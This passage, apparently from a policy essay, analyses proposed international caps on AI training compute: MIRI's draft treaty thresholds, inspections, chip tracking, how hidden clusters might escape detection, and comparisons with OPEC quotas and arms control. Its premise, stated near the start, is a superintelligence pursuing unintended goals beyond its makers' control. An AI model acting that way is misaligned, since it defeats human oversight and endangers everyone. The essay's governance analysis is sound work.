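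The shale plaintiffs also supplied the detail missing in *D'Augusta*. Garcia found that they had plausibly alleged that the companies held back production in parallel, and that the market's structure, shared investors and communications among the companies could support an inference that they had agreed to do so. At this stage a judge assumes that the alleged facts are true.

The producers deny wrongdoing and point out that some of them increased output during the alleged conspiracy. That does not clear them, since a company can grow and still produce less than it would have without an agreement, just as an OPEC member can exceed its quota and still hold oil back. But the increases do make the plaintiffs' case harder to prove. Shale companies had also lost a great deal of money by 2020, and their investors wanted dividends more than new wells. Each company could legally have slowed its drilling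 for that reason alone.

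## Proposed international limits on AI training compute

Some AI researchers want governments to limit computing power by agreement, as OPEC's members limit oil. To train an AI model, developers run huge amounts of data through specialized chips, which adjust billions of numbers inside the model until it performs well. More computation has generally produced more capable models, but nobody fully understands how they work. The researchers fear that somebody will eventually train a superintelligence, an AI much better than people at every mental task, and that its makers will be unable to stop it from pursuing goals they did not intend. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has drafted a treaty to prevent this, takes one of the bleakest views. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the draft calls catastrophe the most likely outcome if anyone builds a superintelligence with present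 methods.

Nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, so a rule about dangerous abilities might take effect too late. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A developer can estimate it in advance, and an inspector can check it. Large training runs also need thousands of expensive chips that only a few companies can make. A compute cap is a legal upper limit on training compute or on the hardware used for it.

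An early draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), borrowed principles from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. MIRI's much more detailed draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), sets out fifteen articles with a commentary on each. Scher and colleagues describe its numbers as best guesses that governments would have to negotiate.

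### What the MIRI draft would limit

The draft measures training compute in floating-point operations, or FLOP, which are single steps of arithmetic. Chips work faster when they use less precise numbers, so a developer might try to reduce the count by switching to a less precise format. To prevent this, the draft counts the operations performed or their equivalent in a standard 16-bit format, whichever is higher.

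| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Only with approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of a model that existed before the agreement, above 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited |

Hardware is measured in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing speed of one H100 chip, made by the American company Nvidia. In realistic use, an H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so sixteen of them would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and about two years to reach 10²⁴.

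The proposed prohibition begins at less compute than developers were already using. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train its V3 model, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP. People could keep using those models but could not train them much further. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much compute makes training dangerous, and to leave a margin for improved training methods.

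Other proposals are far more permissive. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which specify a level above which training would be prohibited. Al Ramiah and colleagues set it at 10²⁵ FLOP, while Anthony Aguirre and a group led by Andrea Miotti each set it at 10²⁷, a thousand times MIRI's figure. A higher limit is easier to enforce. A thousand H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 12 days but would need about 32 years to reach 10²⁷, so under the higher limit inspectors could ignore all but the largest data centres. However, developers could also legally train much more powerful models.

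Under the MIRI draft, every cluster of chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents of capacity would have to be in a facility that its government has declared. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would be affected. Chips would count as a cluster if they were in the same place or connected fast enough to work together, so an owner could not escape the rule by spreading them over several rooms. Governments would have 120 days to locate these clusters and submit a register of them, with serial numbers where available, and would update it every 90 days. They would also give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips. Broken chips would count as working until officials had certified their destruction.

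Owners could keep their chips and use them for permitted work, such as running existing models. Large data centres could stay where they are, but smaller clusters might have to move into a shared facility, where their owners would use them remotely. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory to a declared site, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making the chips.

The draft also restricts research that would make training more efficient, since a limit on compute alone would not stop models from improving. To check compliance, officials would interview researchers, track where they work and protect whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff.

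### Who would inspect and decide

An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would govern the agreement, and a technical body would run it day to day. Inspectors would have continuous access to declared facilities and would also use cameras and measurements of power use and network traffic. If inspectors could not tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

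A developer planning a training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would show the technical body its code and data, and could use only approved techniques. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to agree in writing before the run began. Either country could therefore block such a run anywhere in the agreement's territory.

A government that suspected a hidden site could ask for a challenge inspection. If the council approved, the host country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. But the council would decide by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory or a finding that it had broken the agreement.

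Scher and colleagues try to make up for this by having the two countries verify compliance independently. Each would receive everything the technical body learned and combine it with its own intelligence. One country's veto would not prevent the other from drawing conclusions, and the veto would probably look suspicious.

### Violations, outsiders and withdrawal

When one member accuses another, the accused has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the council then finds a violation, it can require closer monitoring, make the country give up hardware or call for sanctions.

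The draft's last resort is a "Protective Action", which may be a cyberattack on a data centre, the seizure of its chips or a military strike. Any member may take such action without the council's prior approval if it has credible evidence that somebody is developing superintelligence or is about to start. The member must state publicly what it is attacking and when it will stop, and it may not use the attack to take territory. The other members promise not to treat a proportionate strike as aggression. Scher and colleagues cite as precedents the Stuxnet computer attack on Iran's uranium centrifuges and the air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025.

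This threat is much more believable against a small country than against the United States or China. A strike on either could start a war between nuclear powers, and a government that had already broken the agreement might well ignore its promise not to retaliate.

Countries outside the agreement normally could not buy AI chips or the equipment to make them, which would give them a reason to join. They could still rent computing power in monitored data centres, although Scher and colleagues suggest that members could ban that too. Outsiders would also be subject to Protective Actions, even though they had never accepted the rules.

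A member could leave with 12 months' notice if extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests. During those months it would have to surrender or disable its declared clusters and its advanced chip-making equipment. This requirement goes beyond what Scher and colleagues found in earlier treaties, and a government that wanted to leave in order to train a superintelligence would have strong reason to refuse. They acknowledge the difficulty and note that North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept its weapons programme despite sanctions. One remedy they mention is to install switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's clusters.

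### Limits that depend on use and risk

MIRI wants development to stop until researchers know how to make superintelligence safe, which it thinks could take decades. Other researchers would let it continue more slowly. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the U.S. government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The AI Futures Project, a group that publishes detailed scenarios about AI, responded within about a week with *How to pace the US frontier*. The group wrote its ideas for American regulators but also considers them promising for international use.

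One option is to regulate how companies divide their compute. A company might have to spend at least 70 percent on serving outside customers and 25 percent on safety research whose results it publishes, leaving at most 5 percent for making its models more capable. Auditors would not have to judge what counts as safety research, because a company that used the safety share to improve its models would have to publish the results to its competitors and so would gain little. The percentages do not cap total compute, so a company that doubled its chips could also double the compute it spent on making its models more capable. The AI Futures Project would therefore have the government measure how capable the models were becoming and adjust the percentages.

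The AI Futures Project would prefer a system that limits risk directly, if regulators could run it well. Independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the chance that a company's work over the coming period would lead to an irreversible catastrophe, and the company would have to keep that chance below a maximum, such as 1 percent a month. If three companies each ran that risk for 18 months, the combined chance of catastrophe would be about 42 percent. The AI Futures Project admits that this is enormous, but its illustrative estimate of the chance if development continued at full speed is 75 percent.

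A risk limit would reward a company for choosing a safer design, while a compute cap treats safe and dangerous models of the same size alike. But risk estimates would be subjective. Companies would press the assessors for low numbers, and a government could use high ones to punish a company it disliked. The problem would presumably be worse between rival countries, because each would need to trust assessors working inside the other's companies.

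The same group, AI Futures Project, has also published *AI 2040*, a plan presented as a scenario in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to a short outside summary, *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), development continues rapidly in the early 2030s, then pauses in the mid-2030s, once models match human geniuses, so that safety research can catch up.

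### What inspectors could detect now

Limits would be easiest to enforce at known data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could prevent violations there with existing methods, if only by cutting the power. New chips are also fairly easy to track. The Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, TSMC of Taiwan manufactures almost all the advanced processors, and three companies make the special memory that AI chips need. Scher and colleagues add that China is building its own supply chain, which would need separate monitoring.

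Undeclared chips that somebody already owns are much harder to find. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, but has identified the buildings that house only about 15 percent. It looked only for large sites and used public sources, so intelligence agencies could do better. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the remaining chips, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

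The table combines the detection findings of Koopmanschap and Barten with the training times in the MIRI draft.

| H100-equivalents | Approximate power use | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Signs visible from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 megawatts | 3 hours | Very large site with its own power infrastructure |
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | 28 hours | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual for a building of that size |
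| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | 12 days | Chillers like those of a hospital or hotel |
| 100 | 100 kilowatts | 117 days | Almost none; it fits in a 12-metre container |

Satellites can find most undisguised sites down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents. That figure comes from one study, in which a computer program recognized every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four of the smaller ones. Four sites are too few to show exactly where detection fails, but smaller data centres are plausibly harder to recognize because they use the same cooling equipment as ordinary buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten think that nobody could rule out a cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if its owner were hiding it.

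A serious weakness of MIRI's low threshold is that a hidden cluster of 1,000 chips could complete a prohibited training run in less than two weeks, and satellites would probably not notice the cluster. Inspectors would have to rely on sales records, informers and electricity bills. If Scher and colleagues are right that models trained with 10²⁴ FLOP are still safe, one illegal run of that size would not itself produce a superintelligence, so inspectors may have time to catch a violator before it does much harm.

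Several other tools still need development:

- Chips that report or restrict their own use would reduce the need for resident inspectors. Scher and colleagues expect versions that could resist a government's tampering to take two to five years, and think that engineers could refit existing chips in one to two years if inspectors already knew where they were.
- Inspectors need better ways to tell training from the ordinary running of a model. Training currently requires much faster connections between chips, so slower cables would help, but new training methods could weaken this test.
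- A developer could prove what its chips had computed by letting inspectors rerun part of the work. Methods that do this without exposing trade or military secrets are still immature.

Verification may also become harder the longer an agreement lasts. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models two rival countries that pause development while their stocks of chips keep growing. With more chips, a cheater can catch up with the most advanced models sooner, which leaves the other country less time to respond. Cooperation is worthwhile only while the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from the pause. In Gan's example, this condition holds for almost 19 months, or nearly 32 if monitoring costs half as much. These numbers depend on the assumptions, but they are far short of the decades MIRI has in mind. The MIRI draft partly addresses the problem by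 letting the council limit yearly chip production.

### Objections and replies

Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that better monitoring does not give a government a reason to stay in an agreement. He is objecting to the AI Futures Project's plan, but the objection applies to MIRI's as well. Inspectors may discover a violation, but they cannot make a country's next leader want to comply. He also rejects the claim that verification could be "trustless", because each side would still have to trust the inspectors, their equipment and the other side's declaration of how many chips it had at the start.

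MIRI responds that nobody can win a race to superintelligence, so leaders who understood this would see nothing to gain by cheating. Scher and colleagues propose building up to a full agreement in stages, beginning with hotlines and exchanging information. This approach works only as long as both governments hold the same belief about the danger. A leader who thought his own engineers could control a superintelligence would see a great deal to gain by cheating.

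The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* argues that the AI race cannot slow down. It describes a pause proposed by the AI company Anthropic as extremely complex arms control, because well-resourced companies in several countries would have to agree.

Scher and colleagues disagree with people who would rather wait until the danger is clearer. They argue that there may be no warning, and that chips will meanwhile spread to more owners. They add that once a dangerous model exists, governments would have to control how people use it as well as limit training. That last point is now a problem for their own draft agreement, which they wrote when existing models did not seem able to advance AI research much. In June 2026, Anthropic said that its model Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code added to the company's software as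 of May, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development if society struggles* (2026). Writing code is only part of research, but an agreement signed now would probably need stricter controls on the use of existing models than the draft contains.

Another proposal is a short pause, after which AI systems would do the safety research. Scher and colleagues consider this a gamble because early systems may not be good enough to solve the problem, and more capable ones may not be safe enough to trust with it.

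Critics also fear that governments would abuse the power to register chips, watch researchers and ban lines of research. Scher and colleagues accept the risk but think the present course is worse, since it could leave between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology. They suggest narrow legal powers and international oversight as safeguards. These might restrain a democracy, but they seem unlikely to restrain a government that already monitors its scientists.

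Others consider the draft too lenient because it leaves the chips in existence. A country that seized its own monitored data centres could start training at once, whereas it might need a decade to rebuild an industry the agreement had dismantled. Scher and colleagues chose to keep the chips so that people could go on using existing AI, and they rely on inspection and the threat of force to deter a seizure. But with 100,000 H100s, a country could pass the prohibited level in about three hours. Other governments could respond in time only if a dangerous model took much more training than that.

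### Where governments stand

As of early December 2026, no government appears to have endorsed an international cap on training compute. The United States and China, whose agreement matters most, have moved in other directions. In September, President Trump rejected an AI industry proposal to slow development of the most advanced models, saying the United States had to stay ahead of China. *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Chinese President Xi Jinping used a summit in New Delhi that same weekend to promote a Chinese-led network for open-source AI. The executive behind the industry proposal conceded that a verifiable limit between the two countries might not be achievable.

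Later that month, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House pact on AI safety. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball describes it as a continuation of self-regulation, centred on independent audits and internal controls. The commitments are voluntary, and Trump also backed a rapid expansion of data centres (*Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, The Straits Times, 2026).

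## How far limits on compute resemble oil quotas

OPEC is one of the few groups of governments that have limited output of a valuable product by agreement for decades, so its record is a natural guide to how a compute cap might work. Published comparisons of AI limits with OPEC are short and deal mainly with companies or a single government, so the comparisons below without a named source are inferences from the oil cases.

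### Published comparisons with OPEC

In September 2026, when AI executives were publicly discussing a slowdown, Hoffman (2026) doubted in *An ‘AI OPEC’ is unlikely* that their companies could act as a cartel. She compared the AI executives with car executives who wanted to close their factories together early in the pandemic, until their lawyers intervened. Scott (2026), in *Oil Prices, OpenAI's IPO Delay, And The Case For An 'AI OPEC'*, reports two of the reasons she gave in a later panel discussion: OPEC itself has trouble controlling its members' output, and she expects the companies' language models to become very similar.

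The first reason is true, but OPEC's members have probably held back a good deal of oil even while exceeding their quotas. The second is less persuasive, since one country's crude is also much like another's. It does mean that customers could easily switch from a company that slowed down to one that hadn't.

*OPEC for a slow AGI takeoff*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats data as the counterpart of oil and suggests slowing AI research through stronger data protection laws, under which people could sue AI companies. This has little in common with OPEC beyond scarcity, because no group of sellers agrees to limit supply and data isn't used up when someone uses it.

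Divergent Compute's *OPEC for Tokens?* (2026) calls the American government's review of new models a restriction on quantity. A June 2026 executive order asked companies to give the government access to new models 30 days before release. Ten days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its two most advanced models. This is closer to the Railroad Commission than to OPEC, because one government was telling companies under its own law what they could sell.

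### What members gain by complying

An oil agreement raises its members' income. In the five-producer example, each earns $500 million a day if all keep to their quotas and about $278 million with no agreement. The main benefit of a compute cap is a lower chance of catastrophe, which every country enjoys whether or not it complies. This benefit is also harder to show than a higher oil price, because if no catastrophe happens, sceptics can say that none would have happened without the cap.

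Some companies might also profit. The MIRI draft would let people keep using models trained before the agreement, so the companies with the best models would stay ahead without spending money to train better ones. Companies behind them would have reason to object, much as the Emirates objected to a baseline set before it expanded its production capacity.

The temptation to cheat also differs. Suppose two countries each value life under a cap at 100, sole control of a superintelligence at 400, life under a rival's superintelligence at 20, and a catastrophe at 0. Let p be the chance that whoever builds a superintelligence can control it. If both race, each is equally likely to finish first. The table shows one country's expected value.

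| | The other country complies | The other country races |
|---|---|---|
| It complies | 100 | 20p |
| It races | 400p | 210p |

If p is 10 percent and the other country complies, racing is worth 40 and complying is worth 100. If the other country races, racing is worth 21 and complying is worth 2. A government that is very pessimistic about control will comply if it trusts its rival to comply, and race if it doesn't. If p is 40 percent, racing is better whatever the other country does, just as overproducing is always the better choice in the oil example.

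These values are invented, and the example leaves out the extra danger created by rushing. With these numbers, rushing would have to reduce the chance of control by more than 90 percent before complying became the better response to a rival that races. MIRI is right that a shared belief in the danger would make an agreement much easier to keep, but each side would also need good evidence that the other is complying.

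*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), signed by AI company employees, describes a similar problem in which companies and countries are under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". In *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, josefely (2026) imagines the two countries acting only after a "warning shot", an AI incident serious enough to alarm them. Oil producers also tended to accept limits after a shock, as East Texas operators did in 1932 and Russia in 2020. But oil producers could recover from a price collapse, while the first serious AI accident might be too large to recover from.

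### Why one large violation matters more

The price of oil depends on total output, so a drop in one member's output can make up for another's overproduction. Saudi Arabia cut its output in the early 1980s to offset overproduction elsewhere, and in 2018 the collapse of Venezuela's output more than offset Iraq's failure to cut. OPEC can therefore support the price even when some members exceed their quotas.

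If the danger from AI comes from the most powerful model, other developers can't offset a violation by training less. An agreement that caps training at 10²⁴ operations would fail at its main purpose if 99 developers complied and one used 10²⁷. A promise from the violator to do smaller training runs later, like Kazakhstan's promise to produce less oil, wouldn't help much because the model would already exist.

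Small violations are less serious, since a training run 10 percent above the cap would produce only a slightly better model. OPEC's members overproduced by about that much on average for decades. A compute agreement could tolerate some cheating on that scale, but it would need much better protection against large violations than OPEC has ever had.

### Counting barrels and counting chips

Oil is easier to count once it is being shipped. A country that overproduces has to ship the extra barrels every month, and outside firms can track the tankers. A hidden training run, by contrast, may finish in days or weeks, and it produces a file that the owner can copy and send anywhere.

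Advanced chips are easier to count at the factory than oil is at the well, because a few companies make nearly all of them, while East Texas alone had 9,300 wells by the end of 1932. Inspectors who tracked every new chip from the start would know more about capacity than OPEC has ever known about its members' fields. But they would know less about the chips already sold than OPEC knows about its members' oil. Epoch AI has identified the buildings that house only about 15 percent of the leading AI chips, while estimates of Saudi output in June 2025 differed by about 5 percent.

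The World Economic Forum's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (2026) is more optimistic, arguing that regulators can verify compute much as they measure carbon at a smokestack, because cloud companies already record and bill its use. That works as long as the companies keep honest records. OPEC stopped relying on its members' own figures because the members had an interest in the result, and AI companies would have one too.

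In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log how many chip-hours each task takes, who ran it and what it was for. They think determined cheating would defeat the basic version of their method, but that extra auditing could keep the error to about 6 percent even then, making the figures about as accurate as those for Saudi oil. The extra auditing would not help with chips a company had never declared.

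According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), proposals for international agreements depend on tools that are not yet good enough, such as chips that meter their own use and cryptographic proof that a training run followed the rules. OPEC's secondary sources relied on people who watched ports and talked to traders, which required no new technology of this kind.

Both kinds of limit also lead to disputes about what counts. OPEC's quotas cover crude oil but not condensate, so Algeria could sell more liquid fuel. An AI proposal has a similar gap. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that AI companies adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Pretraining is the first stage of training, when a model learns from large amounts of text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts that text. A company would not pass a limit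 until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea of shared measures but pointed to drawbacks. Loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards the model for succeeding at practice tasks. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's capability index, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Kaplan warned that a limit on pretraining alone could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which has its own risks. A cap on total training compute would avoid this problem by counting both stages.

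### National shares or one limit for everyone

If governments divided a total amount of compute among countries, they would probably have to start from what each already had. That would reward countries for building data centres before the agreement.

Basing compute limits on existing capacity would reward countries for expanding before the others do, as OPEC+'s capacity-based baselines already do. Building ahead of an AI agreement would do more harm than drilling unused oil wells, which wastes money, because the extra chips would speed up the development that the agreement was meant to slow. Long negotiations would leave time to build. In East Texas, where the Railroad Commission gave each well the same output limit, the number of wells more than doubled in less than six months.

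The MIRI draft and *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* avoid the problem by setting the same limit for everyone. A cap on each training run gives no country a larger allowance for having more chips, so countries have no baseline to dispute and no reason to exaggerate how many chips they have.

A uniform cap also shares a weakness with the flat allowable per well in East Texas, because it limits the size of each training run but not the number of runs. A country with a hundred times as many chips could do a hundred times as many experiments below the cap and find better training methods sooner. The cap would also preserve the lead of countries whose companies had already trained powerful models. Countries without such models could object, much as Libya did in 1965, that the limit would keep them behind.

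The World Economic Forum's article suggests a third approach, modelled on carbon markets. A regulator would cap the total compute available for high-risk training and issue permits for it. Somebody would still have to decide who received the first permits. Giving them to existing users would again reward those who built capacity early, while an auction would favour the richest companies and countries.

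### Idle wells and idle chips

An idle oil well earns nothing, which was part of the Emirates' reason for leaving OPEC.

A cap on training would not leave most chips idle, because their owners could use them to run existing models for paying customers. In an example from Dean and Larsen, a company under restriction cuts the share of its compute used to improve its models from 66 to 20 percent, and uses 51 percent to serve customers. The company would lose the models it might have trained, but it would still earn money from the chips. In this respect, a compute cap should be easier to comply with than an oil quota.

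Any chips left idle would lose value faster than oil in the ground, so their owners would be impatient to use them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that the computing power a dollar buys grows by a factor of about 1.3 each year. At that rate, the same money would buy 2.2 times as much after three years, and chips left idle for that time would have lost more than half their value.

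Spare oil capacity is useful to buyers in an emergency, as Texas's was in 1967. Compute that an owner could quickly switch to training is mostly a danger to the other members, because it gives them less time to respond if somebody breaks the agreement. It could also serve as a threat, since each side would know the other could resume training. Saudi Arabia used its idle wells this way in 1988 and 2020. But flooding the oil market cost the Saudis only money, whereas a government that resumed a dangerous race as punishment would endanger itself and everyone else.

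### Outsiders and exit

OPEC had no way to stop American shale producers from expanding when oil prices were high. Countries outside a compute agreement would be easier to restrain because few can make advanced chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes barring countries without certified AI regulation from importing these chips. The ban would work somewhat like the Connally Hot Oil Act, which controlled oil at the state border because inspectors could not watch every valve. It would be less effective against China, which is building its own chip industry, and against owners who already had enough chips.

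Leaving an agreement to limit compute would also have different consequences from leaving OPEC. A country that leaves OPEC can expect the other members to keep limiting their output, as they did after the Emirates left.

An agreement that depended mainly on the United States and China probably wouldn't survive if either left. If one began racing, the other would be better off racing too, as in the example with two countries. That makes the threat to end the agreement more believable than it is in OPEC, so neither country could expect to leave and still benefit from the other's restraint. This should discourage both from leaving, unless one thought it could win the race that followed. A smaller country could leave without ending the agreement, so the oil example is a better guide to how such countries would behave.

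### The effect of more efficient training

A given amount of training compute achieves more over time because researchers keep finding more efficient methods, whereas a barrel of oil stays about as useful from one year to the next.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast this happens. They combined the results of 179 models on 38 standard tests into a single score for each model's capability. They then assumed that

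C = k log F + b

where C is the capability score, F is the training compute and b stands for the quality of the methods. To find k, they used three families of models from the company Meta. The models within a family had the same methods but different amounts of compute, so the differences in their scores showed what compute alone contributed. On average k was 0.168. Among leading models b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about six.

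At that rate, a fixed cap would soon permit much more capable models than governments intended. After two years, developers could achieve with 10²⁶ operations what took 36 times as many at the start. To keep the most capable permitted model from improving, governments would have to divide the cap by 36 over those two years. The table repeats the calculation for other rates.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | What 10²⁶ operations achieve after two years, in operations at the start | Cap needed after two years to hold capability constant |
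|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| 3 times | 9 × 10²⁶ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 6 times | 3.6 × 10²⁷ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 50 times | 2.5 × 10²⁹ | 4 × 10²² |

The true rate is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues give a range of 1 to 50 times a year, though the highest figures come from one family of models whose results they distrust. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects other estimates of about three or four times a year. A rate between three and six fits most of this evidence.

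If oil worked the same way, with quotas shrinking by a factor of six each year, Saudi Arabia's December 2026 quota of 10.48 million barrels a day would have to fall to about 290,000 by December 2028. Members would have to accept cuts of about 26 percent every two months. It took a pandemic to get most countries to cut by about 23 percent under the record agreement of April 2020. Even if the yearly factor were three, a compute agreement would need a cut of 24 percent every three months.

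Governments are unlikely to negotiate reductions on that scale repeatedly, given that Angola left OPEC after a dispute over 70,000 barrels a day. They could instead agree in advance on a formula that lowered the cap automatically, just as the Texas Commission used a formula to turn its market estimate into allowables. But they would have to agree on a figure for the gain in efficiency, and each government would want one that suited it, so disputes over that figure could replace disputes over baselines.

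Detection would get harder as the cap fell. A thousand H100 chips would need about three years to perform 10²⁶ operations, but only 32 days to perform 2.8 × 10²⁴. A hidden cluster that was too small to matter at first could therefore, two years later, exceed the cap in about a month.

Over the decades that MIRI has in mind, the cap alone could not work. Suppose efficiency tripled every year for ten years. A cap that started at 10²⁴ operations would have to fall to about 1.7 × 10¹⁹, which a single H100 can perform in less than five hours. This is why the MIRI draft also restricts research into better training methods, something oil quotas never required governments to do.

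### How much compute still matters

Kaplan writes that better algorithms have been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. His colleague Sam McCandlish said that a regulatory threshold of 10²⁶ could miss capable models, and that relying on it had left an incident involving the model-sharing site Hugging Face outside regulation, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (凤凰网, 2026).

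Anthropic had supported that threshold in a California law as a starting point, but since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵. At sixfold progress a year, a tenfold reduction offsets about 15 months of progress, so regulators would need another one soon afterwards. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to cover more of Anthropic's own models than of most competitors'. This makes the recommendation more credible, although a threshold for regulation burdens a company much less than a ban would.

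Compute still matters. Ho and colleagues estimate that the best models' scores rose by 0.55 units a year, and that better methods would have added about 0.3 units a year if training compute had stayed constant. By that estimate, a fixed cap on training compute would have slowed progress by nearly half.

A limit on compute might slow progress further, because researchers need compute to test new methods. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A cap on the size of single training runs would not affect most experiments, but a limit on a company's total hardware would slow those too. The efficiency gains in the table come from years when compute was growing rapidly, and they might well be smaller under a strict limit on hardware.

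Another reason for caution is that many improvements help large training runs more than small ones, according to Davidson (2026) in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* In his invented example, a new design makes training 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵ operations but only 1.1 times at 10²⁰. If that pattern is common, methods developed for huge runs would do less for runs below a low cap, and governments could lower the cap more slowly than the table suggests. However, AI systems now do a growing share of the research, which McCandlish thinks could speed up progress even without much larger training runs.

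### What the IAM decision would protect

If foreign governments limited training on their own territory, an American who sued them for raising the price of AI would face many of the same obstacles as IAM. The Sherman Act may not apply to foreign states, and the governments could claim immunity. Their claim would be stronger than that of OPEC's members, who sell the oil they limit, because a government that limits private companies' data centres is acting as a regulator. Later Supreme Court decisions narrowed immunity for commercial activity but still leave room for immunity when a state regulates. The NOPEC bills would not remove these obstacles, since they cover only oil and gas.

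Private companies that agreed among themselves to slow down would have no such protection. In September 2026 four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google under the Sherman Act, alleging that the companies had made such an agreement. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the plaintiffs built their complaint from the companies' public statements. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, had written that coordinating the pace of development would need an antitrust waiver, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said his company would not wait for one. The suit concerns possible harm to paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

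As in the shale producers' case, the central question is whether the companies made an agreement. Each may lawfully decide to slow down, say so in public, and ask the government to make everyone else do the same. Their statements show that some executives wanted a slower pace, but a promise to one another would be stronger evidence of an agreement. If they made such a promise, good intentions about safety would be a poor defence, because courts are reluctant to excuse a restraint on competition for its social benefits. Informal encouragement from the White House would not be an adequate defence either. In 1940 the Supreme Court rejected a similar defence from oil companies that said federal officials had approved of their scheme.

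The IAM decision also explains only why courts did not act against foreign governments, and gives the American government no power to limit training at home. A treaty would need the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, and courts might not enforce it against companies until Congress passed a statute to carry it out. Congress could also limit training by statute without a treaty, and could protect companies that obeyed the statute from antitrust claims.

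A law that let an agency keep lowering a compute cap would be safer from legal challenge if it stated the purpose of the cap and the grounds for changing it. In the case of oil, the Texas Commission lost in court in 1931 because its order went beyond the purpose in its statute. In 1935 the Supreme Court struck down the first federal ban on hot oil because Congress had given the president power over shipments without a standard for using it.

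### Arms control and other precedents

Most proposals for international AI limits draw on nuclear agreements rather than OPEC. Belfield wants an international AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, and a chip agreement modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Scher and colleagues also organize their draft around inspection and a coalition led by the United States and China.

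Arms control is a better precedent than oil quotas for handling a single large violation. One secret bomb matters even if every other country complies, and inspectors look for diverted material instead of averaging compliance across members. Nuclear agreements have also limited a dangerous technology while allowing peaceful uses, as a compute cap would. But the amount of uranium needed for a bomb does not fall sixfold every year, so nuclear limits have not needed to tighten as quickly as limits on AI might.

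*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews this literature and also notes that the atomic bombing of Hiroshima in 1945 produced a more unified political response than AI has so far. Some of the authors it covers prefer other models, including the bodies that set aviation and financial standards, the UN's climate science panel, and CERN, the European physics laboratory. Others would combine features of several. These bodies could help governments agree on facts and share research, but most have little experience of making a powerful country give up something it badly wants.

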